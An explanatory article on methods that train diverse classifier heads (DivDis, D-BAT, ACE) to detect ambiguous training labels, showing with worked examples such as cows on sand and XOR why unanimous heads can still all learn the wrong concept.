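# When Diverse Classifier Heads Agree but Have All Learned the Wrong Concept

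## What does it mean when diverse classifier heads agree?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "camel", to an input, such as a photograph. Engineers usually train it on examples that people have labelled, then run it on new inputs. The labelled examples often don't determine which rule the classifier should follow, because several rules reproduce every label and differ only on the new inputs. Since 2022, researchers have addressed this problem by training several classifiers instead of one. All of them have to fit the labelled examples, while the training procedure pushes them to give different answers on unlabelled ones. If the classifiers end up different, the labels allowed more than one rule, and a person can choose among them. If they end up the same despite the push, concluding that the labels allowed only one rule requires an extra assumption, which can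 fail.

### Cows, camels and two rules that both fit

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use a simple running example. The training photographs show cows standing on grass and camels standing on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background, and both would score perfectly. They come apart only when a new kind of photograph arrives:

| Photograph | Label by animal | Label by background |
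|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow |

Medicine has a well-known case of the same thing. Many chest X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to spot the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, sees this as a general problem. *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer he co-wrote (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), describes most human concepts as bundles of correlated features that can stop being correlated when the world changes. It calls the task of extending a concept safely past that point concept extrapolation. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he proposes that an AI system should generate several candidates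 for what its goal could mean when it finds that its features are no longer correlated. Such a system needs a detector for when the correlations break. If the detector misses the change, the system continues with one meaning and has no reason to consider the others.

The *intended concept* is the labelling rule that the labellers want the classifier to follow, including on new data. The *source data* are the labelled training examples, here the cows on grass and camels on sand. The *target data* are unlabelled examples from the new setting where the classifier will be used. *Concept ambiguity* exists when several concepts fit the source labels but give different labels on the target data.

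Ambiguity therefore depends on the target data. If every new photograph again showed a cow on grass or a camel on sand, the two rules would always give the same label, and it would not matter for those photographs which one the classifier had learned. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data) that training classifiers to disagree on unlabelled data cannot separate two rules that give the same labels on those data. Armstrong makes a related point on AXRP with images of one digit above another, where two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also be enough to classify the images. Unlabelled images that pair a zero with a one distinguish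 the top digit from the bottom digit, while images that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another distinguish different features.

### Features, heads and the version space

Most of these classifiers are neural networks with two parts. A large *backbone* turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$. When several classifiers use the same backbone, these numbers are their *shared features*. A *head* is a small classifier $g$ that turns the features into a label, so the whole system computes $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$. Many heads are linear, meaning they multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold.

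The *head class* is the set of all functions that a head can compute from the features, for example all linear rules. Combining every allowed head with every set of features the backbone can supply gives the *hypothesis class* $\mathcal{F}$, the full stock of input-to-label rules available to the system. Its members that fit the source labels make up the *version space*:

$$V = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : f(x) = y \text{ for every source example } (x, y)\}.$$

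Lee and colleagues use a slightly looser set, the members of $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected loss on the source distribution is at most a small $\varepsilon$. They also treat two functions as the same if they give the same label to every target example.

A concept is *expressible* if some member of $\mathcal{F}$ computes it correctly on both source and target data. Concept ambiguity, as defined above, does not depend on $\mathcal{F}$, so two concepts can fit the labels and differ on the target data even if the system could learn only one of them.

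### Diversify and Disambiguate

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one network with a shared backbone and $N$ heads that differ only in their last-layer weights. Each training step passes a batch of source examples and a batch of target examples through the network and computes a sum of three terms.

First, the source loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, which is small when a head gives high probability to the correct label. It keeps every head in or near the version space.

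Next comes a penalty on the mutual information between the heads' target predictions. For heads $i$ and $j$ with predicted labels $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big).$$

The left-hand distribution is how often each pair of labels occurs across the target examples. The right-hand one is how often each pair would occur if the two heads were statistically independent. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between them and is zero only when they match.

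Suppose the four kinds of photograph in the table are equally common in the target data. Two heads that both classify by background answer "cow, cow" half the time and "camel, camel" the other half, so their mutual information is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the highest value possible with two labels. If one of them is replaced by a head that classifies by animal, each of the four label pairs occurs a quarter of the time. The two heads' answers are then independent, so the penalty drops to zero.

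Lee and colleagues object to maximising disagreement between heads because a head that always outputs the opposite of another disagrees with it completely while relying on the same features. A mutual information penalty is as high for such a pair as for two identical heads.

A further term, which is optional, deals with a loophole. A head that answers "cow" to every target photograph has zero mutual information with any other head and may still fit the source data. The regulariser therefore compares each head's overall label frequencies on the target data with an expected distribution $p(y)$, for which the source label frequencies are a natural choice. Write $S_i$ for the source loss of head $i$, $R_i$ for its regulariser and $M_{ij}$ for the mutual-information penalty on heads $i$ and $j$. Training then minimises

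$$\sum_i \big(S_i + \lambda_2 R_i\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two added terms.

After this "diversify" stage, a person has to choose a head. DivDis ranks the target examples by the total distance between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$, and the person provides the true labels for the top few. The head with the highest accuracy on them becomes the final classifier. In the cow and camel case, one labeled photograph of a cow in the desert would be enough. The experiments used 16 labels by default. Because the labeled examples are those on which the heads differ most, this procedure tends to skip the *agreed region*, the target inputs on which all trained heads give the same label. As Benoit and colleagues note, it also cannot recover the right hypothesis if the first stage missed it, because it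 only chooses among the existing heads.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis, which pushes heads to differ, on a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Bird type and background matched perfectly in the source data. Two ordinary networks trained independently reached 34.8% accuracy on the combination of bird and background where they did worst, while DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%. Neural networks have a strong bias towards the simplest rule that fits, so agreement between ordinary networks is poor evidence about what other rules the labels allow. Agreement between heads pushed to differ looks like better evidence. In a two-dimensional toy problem, 20 linear DivDis heads spanned the whole set of linear classifiers consistent with the source data, which is the most a search of that version space could achieve.

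### Separate models: D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at the same time, called D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training). It trains whole models, one after another, with no backbone in common. The first model trains in the ordinary way. The second minimises its source loss plus $\alpha$ times an agreement penalty, which for two labels and one target example $\tilde{x}$ is

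$$\mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}} = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big).$$

Here $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first model gives to label 0 on that example, and so on. If both models give "cow" a 99% probability, the penalty is about 3.9. If the second model gives "camel" a 99% probability instead, the penalty falls to 0.02.

The paper proves that the penalty works as hoped in a simplified setting that maps directly onto the cows and camels. Suppose the first model classifies by background, and the target data consists of equal numbers of cows on sand and camels on grass. The second model must then classify by animal to fit the source labels and contradict the first model on every target photograph. The proof depends on the target data containing such mismatched cases.

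Keeping the models separate avoids a limitation of an earlier method, which attached its classifiers to a fixed, pre-trained backbone. Pagliardini and colleagues observe that any feature the backbone has already discarded is lost.

They also argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, because it gives the worst possible score to two models that contradict each other on every target example. In their rerun of the toy problem from the DivDis paper, maximizing disagreement selected the correct classifier and minimizing mutual information selected a wrong one. However, the rerun used only target points on which the two candidate rules differ, whereas the original target data covered all four combinations of the rules' predictions. Benoit and colleagues showed that D-BAT recovers the true rule when the competing rule contradicts it on all the unlabelled data, as in the rerun,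 and that a sequential version of DivDis recovers it when the two rules agree on half, as in the original data.

### A chosen share of the target data: ACE

A later method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), starts from that dependence. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *mix rate* as the share of target examples on which the competing concepts give different labels. The user supplies a lower bound on the mix rate, and ACE requires the heads to disagree on only that share of the examples.

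Two heads can disagree in two patterns, with the first head answering 0 and the second 1, or the reverse. For each target example, ACE multiplies the heads' probabilities to get the probability of each pattern. For each pattern, it then selects the examples where that pattern is already most likely and trains the heads to make it more likely. With 1,000 target photographs and a lower bound of 0.1 split evenly between the patterns, ACE would select 50 photographs for each pattern and would not train the heads to disagree on the other 900. The selection changes as the heads change, and by default the bound rises gradually from zero during training. As long as the bound does not exceed the true mix rate, a pair of heads that computes the true concepts incurs no loss.

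Users who do not know the mix rate can try to infer it by running ACE with a series of lower bounds on it, as Daniels and colleagues propose, and computing the validation loss on held-out source and target examples each time. In theory, this loss stays roughly level until the bound passes the true mix rate and then worsens, so the user picks the highest bound before the loss worsens. In their tests, this signal was very strong on synthetic image sets and moderate on more realistic ones. They concede that their cut-off rule is somewhat ad hoc, since they set it knowing the right answers.

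### What a user would see if there were no ambiguity

All three methods are designed to find concepts that differ. A user who wants to know whether any exist has to work out from how the methods work what the results would look like if there were none.

In DivDis, if all members of the version space give the same labels on the target data, a head can reduce the mutual-information penalty only by getting source examples wrong. If $\lambda_1$ is moderate, the source loss outweighs the penalty and the heads stay alike. The user then sees low source loss, high mutual information, and near-zero distances throughout the ranking of target examples.

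D-BAT should behave similarly, with the second model ending up as a near copy of the first. The outcome depends a good deal on $\alpha$, which sets how strongly the second model is pushed to disagree with the first. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to one millionth, and they warn that too strong a push can force the second model into errors where the first was right. Too weak a push may leave the models alike.

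ACE's loss penalizes its heads unless they disagree on some of the target data. If both heads put 99% on the same label for a selected photograph, that photograph adds about 4.6 to the loss. When no allowed pair of heads can disagree on the target data and still fit the source labels, the validation loss should worsen at even the smallest positive bound. This prediction is an extrapolation from the ACE procedure. Daniels and colleagues assume that the concepts differ somewhere on the target data, and they tested mix rates from 0.1 to 1.0, so they never tried a mix rate of zero.

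Daniels and colleagues note that heads may learn to disagree on the basis of unrelated features, so a positive result can be a false alarm. A false alarm wastes some labelling effort, but a false negative is worse because nothing prompts anyone to look further.

### From "the heads agree" to "only one concept fits"

Lee and colleagues state that DivDis will not produce diverse functions when only one function can reach a low training loss. It does not follow that if the heads agree, only one concept fits the labels, and their paper does not draw that inference.

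Part of the gap arises because training may not find the differing rules that the version space contains. In the two-dimensional toy problem, the DivDis heads had similar decision boundaries until around the hundredth training step and diverged only afterwards. Stopping training by then would have left the heads in agreement on a problem designed to be ambiguous. Longer training or a stronger penalty can fix this failure.

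The rest of the gap is harder to close. In the paper's statement, "function" means a member of the hypothesis class, which excludes any concept the heads cannot express, however well it fits the labels. Suppose the backbone keeps only one fact about each photograph, whether the ground is green or sandy. To fit the source labels, every head must then answer "cow" for green and "camel" for sandy. The heads therefore stay alike under any penalty that leaves the source fit intact, and they all call the cow in the desert a camel. The user sees the same low source loss, high mutual information and near-zero distances as in a case with no ambiguity, even though two concepts fit the labels and no head could learn the intended one. Ranking disputed examples doesn't help because there are none, and only a label from the agreed region could expose the error.

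The original papers rule out this possibility by assumption. Lee and colleagues assume that a function that performs well on the target data lies inside their near-optimal set. Pagliardini and colleagues assume an ideal function that is optimal on both source and target data. These assumptions are easy to satisfy because their $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible labelling function. Benoit and colleagues, who restate both methods in one notation, let $\mathcal{H}$ contain only the hypotheses that a given learning algorithm can express. Under that narrower definition, the assumption requires that the system can express the intended concept, which is false for the green-or-sandy backbone.

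People rely on agreement in practice. Pagliardini and colleagues use their models' combined predictions to measure uncertainty, so they treat confident agreement on an input as a sign of low uncertainty. When the intended concept was never available to any of the models, this leads to *false assurance*, which means concluding from agreement that the system has identified the intended concept when it has not. The central question about agreement among diverse heads is whether a user can ever rule this out, and on what grounds.

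## How can every head agree and still be wrong?

Two examples, each small enough to check by hand, show how false assurance arises. In Example A, the backbone drops the property that the intended concept depends on. In Example B, the backbone keeps everything, but the heads are too simple to compute the concept. In both examples, the heads fit every source label, so nothing in the training results looks wrong.

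### Example A: the features lack the concept

Every input has two binary properties, $u$ and $w$. In the cows and camels example, $u$ could be 1 for sand and 0 for grass, and $w$ could be 1 for a camel and 0 for a cow. The intended concept is $w$. In the source data, $u$ and $w$ are always equal, and both values occur. The target data contain 400 points, 100 for each combination of $u$ and $w$, so the two properties are independent there. The backbone keeps only $u$, so $\phi(x) = u$.

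A head that receives one binary number can compute only four functions of it: always 0, always 1, $u$ itself and the opposite of $u$. The source data contain points with $u = 0$ and label 0, and points with $u = 1$ and label 1. Only $u$ itself fits both, so every head that fits the source data must output $u$, whether it is a linear rule or a deep network.

| $u$ | $w$ | Target points | Intended label | Label from every head |
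|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The heads agree on all 400 points and are wrong on the 200 where $u$ and $w$ differ. As with the green-or-sandy backbone, no diversity penalty can make them disagree while they still fit the source data. Raising the DivDis penalty until the heads no longer fit the source labels wouldn't help either, because each of the four functions of $u$ is right on 200 of the 400 points.

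If the backbone keeps both properties, linear heads can compute all four functions that fit the source data: $u$, $w$, "$u$ and $w$", and "$u$ or $w$". There are four because the source data fix the labels only for (0,0) and (1,1). A head that outputs $u$ and a head that outputs $w$ disagree on exactly the 200 points that every head got wrong when $w$ was missing. Of the possible pairs, only this one has zero mutual information, so the penalty favours the pair that contains the intended concept. The two-dimensional toy problem of Lee and colleagues has the same structure, with continuous coordinates in place of $u$ and $w$. Deleting the horizontal coordinate, which determines the true label there, would make their heads agree.

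Example A fails because a source input with $u = 0, w = 0$ and a target input with $u = 0, w = 1$ collide, meaning they have the same features but different intended labels. No function of the features can label both correctly.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which collisions affect every target input. The inputs are points on a line. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. A rule that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is right for both sets. The feature map adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input, so both sets land between 0 and 1. The source input −0.25 and the target input 1.75 now share the feature value 0.75, although their labels are 1 and 0. Source and target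 labels are also opposite at every other feature value, so a head that gets all the source data right gets all the target data wrong.

Training could plausibly produce such a map. Many methods for adapting a classifier to new data train the backbone to give source and target data the same distribution of features, and this map does so perfectly. Daniels and colleagues suggest that future versions of ACE could penalise the distance between the two distributions to address a different failure, in which heads disagree over unrelated features. The counterexample shows that aligning the distributions can also destroy the intended concept while the classifier still fits the source data perfectly.

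### Example B: the heads cannot compute the concept

Here each input is a pair of bits $(a, b)$, and the backbone passes both on unchanged. The intended concept is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. The source data contain (0,0), labeled 0, and (1,0) and (0,1), both labeled 1. They never include (1,1), for which the intended label is 0.

A linear head computes a score $s(a,b) = v_1 a + v_2 b + c$ and outputs 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. To fit the three source points it needs

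$$s(0,0) = c \le 0, \qquad s(1,0) = v_1 + c > 0, \qquad s(0,1) = v_2 + c > 0.$$

The score at the missing point is then

$$s(1,1) = v_1 + v_2 + c = (v_1 + c) + (v_2 + c) - c > 0,$$

because both brackets are positive and $-c$ is at least zero. Every linear head that fits the source data therefore labels (1,1) as 1. (Counting a score of exactly zero as a 1 gives the same result.) On 400 target points, 100 per combination, all such heads output "$a$ or $b$". They agree everywhere and are wrong on the 100 points at (1,1).

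*Chapter 8* of an online course on neural networks describes XOR as the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron, a kind of linear classifier, cannot compute. A perceptron trained on all four points can't fit them, so the failure shows up as training error. Example B leaves out the one point that would expose the problem, so the training error is zero.

A head with one hidden layer can compute XOR. One hidden unit outputs 1 when $a + b > 0.5$, and another does so when $a + b > 1.5$. The head subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5. At (1,1) both units output 1, so the head outputs 0, as intended. Another head of the same form can ignore the second unit and compute "$a$ or $b$". These two heads fit every source label and disagree on exactly the 100 points at (1,1). Their mutual information is about 0.22, compared with 0.56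 for two copies of "$a$ or $b$", so a diversity penalty is now lower for the pair that disagrees.

Changing the features would work too. If the backbone also supplied the product $ab$, a linear head could compute XOR by checking whether $a + b - 2ab$ exceeds 0.5. So whether a head class is too weak depends on the features it receives.

### Present in the features, but unusable

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure that tells the two examples apart. Ordinary (Shannon) mutual information counts everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could work out about a label. Xu and colleagues restrict the observer to a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, which here can be the head class. For features $\phi$ and a label $Y$, the usable information is

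$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \phi),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \phi)$ is the lowest average log loss that any member of $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when predicting $Y$ from the features, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without them.

Here $Y$ is the intended label on the target data. In Example A, $u$ and $w$ are independent, so the usable information is zero for every possible head class. In Example B, the features determine the label completely, so the Shannon information is $\log 2$, but the usable information is still zero for linear heads that output probabilities. A linear head labels 300 of the 400 points correctly, but log loss penalizes confident mistakes, and the head's loss on the fourth combination cancels its gains on the other three. Adding the product $ab$ to the features raises the usable information to $\log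 2$.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds as much Shannon information as the plain text but is far less useful to a reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, whose features can encode a label so nonlinearly that little of the information is usable. Further processing can recover a label in that form, but not what the backbone has dropped, because no computation on the features can increase their Shannon information about the label. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly states that features create no new information and only make existing information easier to use.

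### Four ways to miss the intended concept

The examples cover two of the stages where a system can fail to capture a concept. It can also fail earlier, when the input doesn't record the concept, or later, when training doesn't find a rule that the system could have computed.

| Cause | When it applies | What could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The input never recorded the concept | Two situations with different intended labels produce the same input | New measurements |
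| The backbone discards it | Two inputs with different intended labels have the same features | A different or retrained backbone |
| The head class cannot compute it | The features tell the labels apart, but no allowed head maps them to the right labels | Richer heads, or features that make the concept simpler |
| Search failure | The system could compute the concept, but no trained head does | A different training objective, longer training or more heads |

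Of the four causes, only a search failure leaves the concept expressible. A user can't identify the cause from the heads' answers alone, because all four can produce agreement.

Lee and colleagues' results on picture collages illustrate both ends of the table. Each collage combines a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object. All four predict the label in the source data, and the aim is to find a classifier for each. The original collages shrink every picture to 8×8 pixels, and Lee and colleagues note that this loses a lot of visual detail. No backbone can restore that detail. An "upper bound oracle" in their comparison reached 99.7% accuracy on the digits but only 68.7% on the objects, though the limits of the network may explain part of that gap.

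The same task exposed a search failure. An earlier method by Teney and colleagues pushes models to respond to different parts of the input. With 16 separate networks, it reached 72.1% accuracy on the house numbers and 64.6% on the clothing. When the 16 networks shared most of their weights, both figures fell to about 50%, or chance, while digit accuracy rose to 99.7%. All the networks had apparently learned the digits. DivDis, with four heads on a shared backbone and slightly fewer weights in total, reached 75.1% and 66.1%. A shared network of about that size can therefore represent the house-number and clothing rules, so the training method most likely caused the failure.

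According to *Chapter 11* of the online course, researchers in 1969 could build a network that computes XOR by choosing the weights by hand, but they had no broadly effective way to train one. *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks* (Yang, 2025) says more generally that one hidden layer is enough to represent a close approximation of any function, but not necessarily enough to learn it.

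The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes how heads on a frozen backbone can learn similar decision functions when trained only to fit the labels, even though they start from different weights. Its remedy is a training objective that pushes the heads to behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. This objective can separate the heads if the features contain both $u$ and $w$. If the features contain only $u$, the heads look just as collapsed, but the objective does not help.

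Statisticians have names for these errors. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) use "approximation error" for the error that remains in the best member of the hypothesis class, and "estimation bias" for the systematic gap between that member and the average trained model. They argue that the usual uncertainty estimates, including those from ensembles, omit both. More data of the same kind doesn't remove approximation error. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that the best rule in a badly chosen class can differ from the truth even with infinite data and perfectly stable training.

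In many cases, an overly narrow class produces a detectable sign of the problem. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of linear models on a highly nonlinear problem, where a typical ensemble misattributes its approximation error to noise in the data and so reports more uncertainty. Examples A and B give no such warning, because the heads fit the source data perfectly and the approximation error appears only on the target data, where the user has no labels.

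### Frozen and trainable backbones

Freezing the backbone fixes the set of rules the heads can learn. A diversity penalty changes only which of those rules they learn, so it cannot add $w$ to features that lack it. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) describes this limit in terms of uncertainty: an ensemble on one fixed backbone cannot capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of backbone. Its members can still disagree somewhat by giving more weight to weak features. Unlike the backbone in Example A, a real one may keep a faint trace of $w$, which a penalty might then amplify.

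Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tried to locate this kind of loss in a simulated robot task. Three networks predicted how a block would move when pushed, using features from the same frozen image encoder. They had different starting weights and training samples, but training included no penalty for similarity. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose 2.79-fold, while disagreement among the networks fell by 23%.

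To see whether the encoder had dropped the evidence, Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier to tell the encoded frames of slippery runs from those of normal runs. It scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so some of the evidence had survived. They caution that the classifier may have picked up on differences in the block's path instead of the change in the floor. For two other changes, higher friction and a sluggish robot arm, classifiers scored only about 0.6 on the encoded frames, against 0.88 on raw pixels, so the encoder had discarded much of the evidence in those images.

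The next test removed the evidence of motion by replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, this barely changed the error of the publicly released version of the predictor, so that network had not been using the block's motion, although its architecture allowed it to compare frames. Khan and Šiljak attribute this to the training data, in which friction never varied and the next frame could be predicted almost entirely from the current frame and the robot's action. By the definitions above, the slippery floor is a search failure, while higher friction and the sluggish arm are at least partly losses in the backbone.

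Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not fix the problem, because diversity cannot create a distinction that is absent from the predictions. The argument is convincing for networks that differ only in their starting weights. A penalty for agreement on slippery-floor data would also change what the networks learn from the frames, but Khan and Šiljak did not test one.

If the backbone is trainable, a penalty can change the features too. DivDis updates the backbone and the heads together at each training step. Suppose the backbone in Example A starts out keeping only $u$. Also keeping $w$ would let the heads disagree on 200 target points without losing any source accuracy, so the training objective rewards it. The backbone can learn $w$ only if the input contains it and the architecture can extract it. The target data must also include points where $u$ and $w$ differ.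 Without such points, the method fails for a different reason, and wrong source labels can also make it fail.

The hypothesis class of a trainable system includes every set of features that the backbone could learn, so if training ends without $w$, the search has failed. If a frozen backbone lacks $w$, the heads cannot express the concept at all. Jiménez and colleagues point out that approximation error vanishes for universal approximators, which include many types of deep network, and they consider estimation bias the more pressing problem in modern deep learning. Their point applies to a network that can adjust all its layers, but a linear head on a frozen backbone is not a universal approximator of functions of the original input.

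Even a trainable backbone may be too narrow. Suppose it outputs only one number, $r = \alpha u + \beta w$, and each head compares $r$ with a threshold. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a threshold of 0.5 gives "$u$ or $w$" and a threshold of 2.5 gives "$u$ and $w$". Both heads fit the source data, and their mutual information is only 0.08. No choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lets one head compute $u$ and another compute $w$, so 0.08 is the lowest mutual information two heads can reach without source errors. They disagree on the 200 points where $u$ and $w$ differ, and each is right on half of those. The user would correctly learn that the labels were ambiguous, but neither head computes the intended concept.

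## When does agreement guarantee a correct answer?

In Examples A and B, all the heads agree and are wrong. A short proof shows which assumptions a user has to make to rule this out.

### The unanimity principle

In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) set out to build a system that either answers correctly or says "don't know". Their task was semantic parsing, which turns a question such as "area of Ohio" into a formal database query. Their system answers only when every model that fits the training data gives the same answer. They call this the unanimity principle.

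Suppose the intended concept $f^*$ belongs to the hypothesis class $\mathcal{F}$ and gives every source example its recorded label. Then, by definition, $f^*$ belongs to the version space $V$. If all members of $V$ give a new input $x$ the same label, $f^*$ gives it that label too, so the label is correct. The argument doesn't depend on where $x$ came from, so it holds for target data however much they differ from the source data.

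No cautious system could answer more often, because if two members of $V$ disagree about $x$, either could be the intended concept, and the source labels don't determine which.

The proof needs three conditions. One is that the concept is expressible, which Examples A and B violate. When $f^*$ is missing from $V$, a unanimous answer reflects only what the remaining rules have in common.

The concept also has to fit the source labels, and a single labelling mistake can prevent that. Suppose the source data include one cow on sand labelled "camel". The rule that classifies by animal no longer fits. Every remaining rule based on animal and background labels a cow on sand "camel", so the heads agree on the wrong answer. Khani and colleagues protect against such errors by keeping every model that would fit after a limited number of corrections to the training outputs. The guarantee then holds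 if the user sets the limit high enough, but the system outputs "don't know" more often.

Finally, agreement among the trained heads has to reflect agreement across the whole version space. The theorem is about every member of $V$, but a user sees only the trained heads, perhaps two or twenty of them. If another member of $V$ disagrees with them, that member may be the intended concept.

### Can two models stand in for all of them?

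In one setting, agreement between two models is enough to guarantee a correct answer. Khani and colleagues represent a model as a table of how many times each word contributes each database term to the query. The output for a question is the sum of its words' contributions. Suppose the training data contain "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa". The first output minus the second plus the third equals the output for "area of Ohio". Every table that fits the data must therefore produce this output, even if the data don't determine which word contributes which term.

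If fractional counts are allowed, infinitely many tables can fit, and together they form a convex set. Khani and colleagues pick one table inside this set and draw another at random from a small ball around it, where the ball extends in every direction that the set does. If both tables give the same output for a question, then with probability 1 all the tables in the set do. This is because the output is a linear function of the table. If the output varies at all across the set, the tables that match the first one's output form a thin slice of the ball. A random draw has zero probability of landing in that slice, just as a random point in a disc has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line.

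This result does not carry over to classifier heads, because heads output labels rather than exact quantities. Suppose there is a single feature, with one source example at 0 labelled 0 and another at 1 labelled 1. Any threshold between 0 and 1 fits both examples. If two heads draw their thresholds independently and uniformly from that range, they disagree about a target input at 0.1 only when exactly one threshold falls below 0.1. The probability of this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. The heads agree the other 82% of the time, even though the version space is split on that input.

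For neural heads, the weights that fit the data generally don't form a convex set, and training doesn't sample from them at random. Even with a diversity penalty, training can fail to find heads that fit the data but disagree with each other.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives an exact test for linear heads on fixed features. The test adds the new input to the source data, first with one label and then with the other, and checks each time whether a linear rule can still fit all the data. If only one label works, every linear head that fits the source data must give that label. In Example B, the test correctly shows that all such heads output 1 for the missing point (1,1), although the intended label is 0. The test covers even heads that nobody trained, but it doesn't establish whether any linear head can express the intended concept.

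### No errors on GeoQuery

Khani and colleagues also tested their method on GeoQuery, a standard collection of 880 real questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. Their assumptions were false for these questions. For example, a word's meaning can depend on its neighbours, so "largest" maps to one database term in "largest river" and another in "largest city". They reduced the mismatch between their assumptions and the data by working with pairs of adjacent words, and they discarded training examples that their best-fitting table could not reproduce.

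The system made no errors at any training set size. With the full training set, it recovered the right database terms for 70% of the test questions. In 84% of those cases, there was only one known way to combine the terms into a query, so the system produced complete, correct queries for 59% of the test questions. The best conventional system at the time reached 91.1% on both precision (the share of its answers that were right) and recall (the share of all questions it got right), but it could not guarantee that any individual answer was correct.

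This is encouraging, but 59% of 280 is only about 165 answers. If they are a random sample, getting all 165 right is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.8%, at 95% confidence. The test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions. The result therefore suggests that the method can tolerate mild violations on familiar data, but it provides little evidence about target data in which the source data's correlations no longer hold.

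Expressibility mattered in this experiment too. One database term appears in every GeoQuery query unless the question contains a proper noun. A table that can only add terms cannot express that pattern. Khani and colleagues found that a larger class, which allows negative counts, modelled the data better. In that class, every question adds the term and a proper noun subtracts it.

### Why a weaker class looks more certain

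Khani and colleagues note that enlarging the class lets more models fit the data, so the system can answer fewer questions. Restricting the class has the opposite effect, which explains why restricted heads look so certain. If $\mathcal{F}_1$ is a subset of $\mathcal{F}_2$, then its version space $V_1$ is a subset of $V_2$, so all models in $V_1$ agree on any input where all models in $V_2$ agree. As long as some rule still fits the source labels, removing rules from the class can enlarge the region of unanimity but never shrink it.

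The table below shows the effect for the 400 target photographs of Example A, where $u$ is the background and the intended concept $w$ is the animal. None of these photographs appears in the source data. Each class in the table contains the one above it.

| Rules in the class | Rules that fit the source labels | Target photographs with a unanimous answer | Wrong unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
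| Functions of $u$ alone | $u$ | 400 | 200 |
| The same, plus "$u$ or $w$" | $u$; "$u$ or $w$" | 300 | 100 |
| All functions of $u$ and $w$ | $u$; $w$; "$u$ and $w$"; "$u$ or $w$" | 200 | 0 |
| Every labelling of the individual photographs | $2^{400}$ labellings of the target data | 0 | 0 |

A user without target labels cannot see the last column, and the weakest class looks best in the column before it. For the class with two fitting rules, the heads disagree on 100 photographs, so the user learns that the labels were ambiguous. But if the user then trusts the heads wherever they agree, a third of those answers are wrong.

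A small class isn't necessarily a problem, since one containing only $w$ would agree on all 400 photographs and be right every time. But a class containing only $u$ would agree just as much, so the amount of agreement doesn't distinguish the two.

*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) certifies agreement among all heads that use fixed features and whose preference for one class over the others changes no faster than a rate $L$ as the features change. If every head must prefer the correct class at a labelled example by a margin of at least $m$, then every head must also give that class to all inputs whose features lie within a distance $m/L$ of the example's. Halving $L$ admits fewer heads and, for the same margin, doubles the certified distance.

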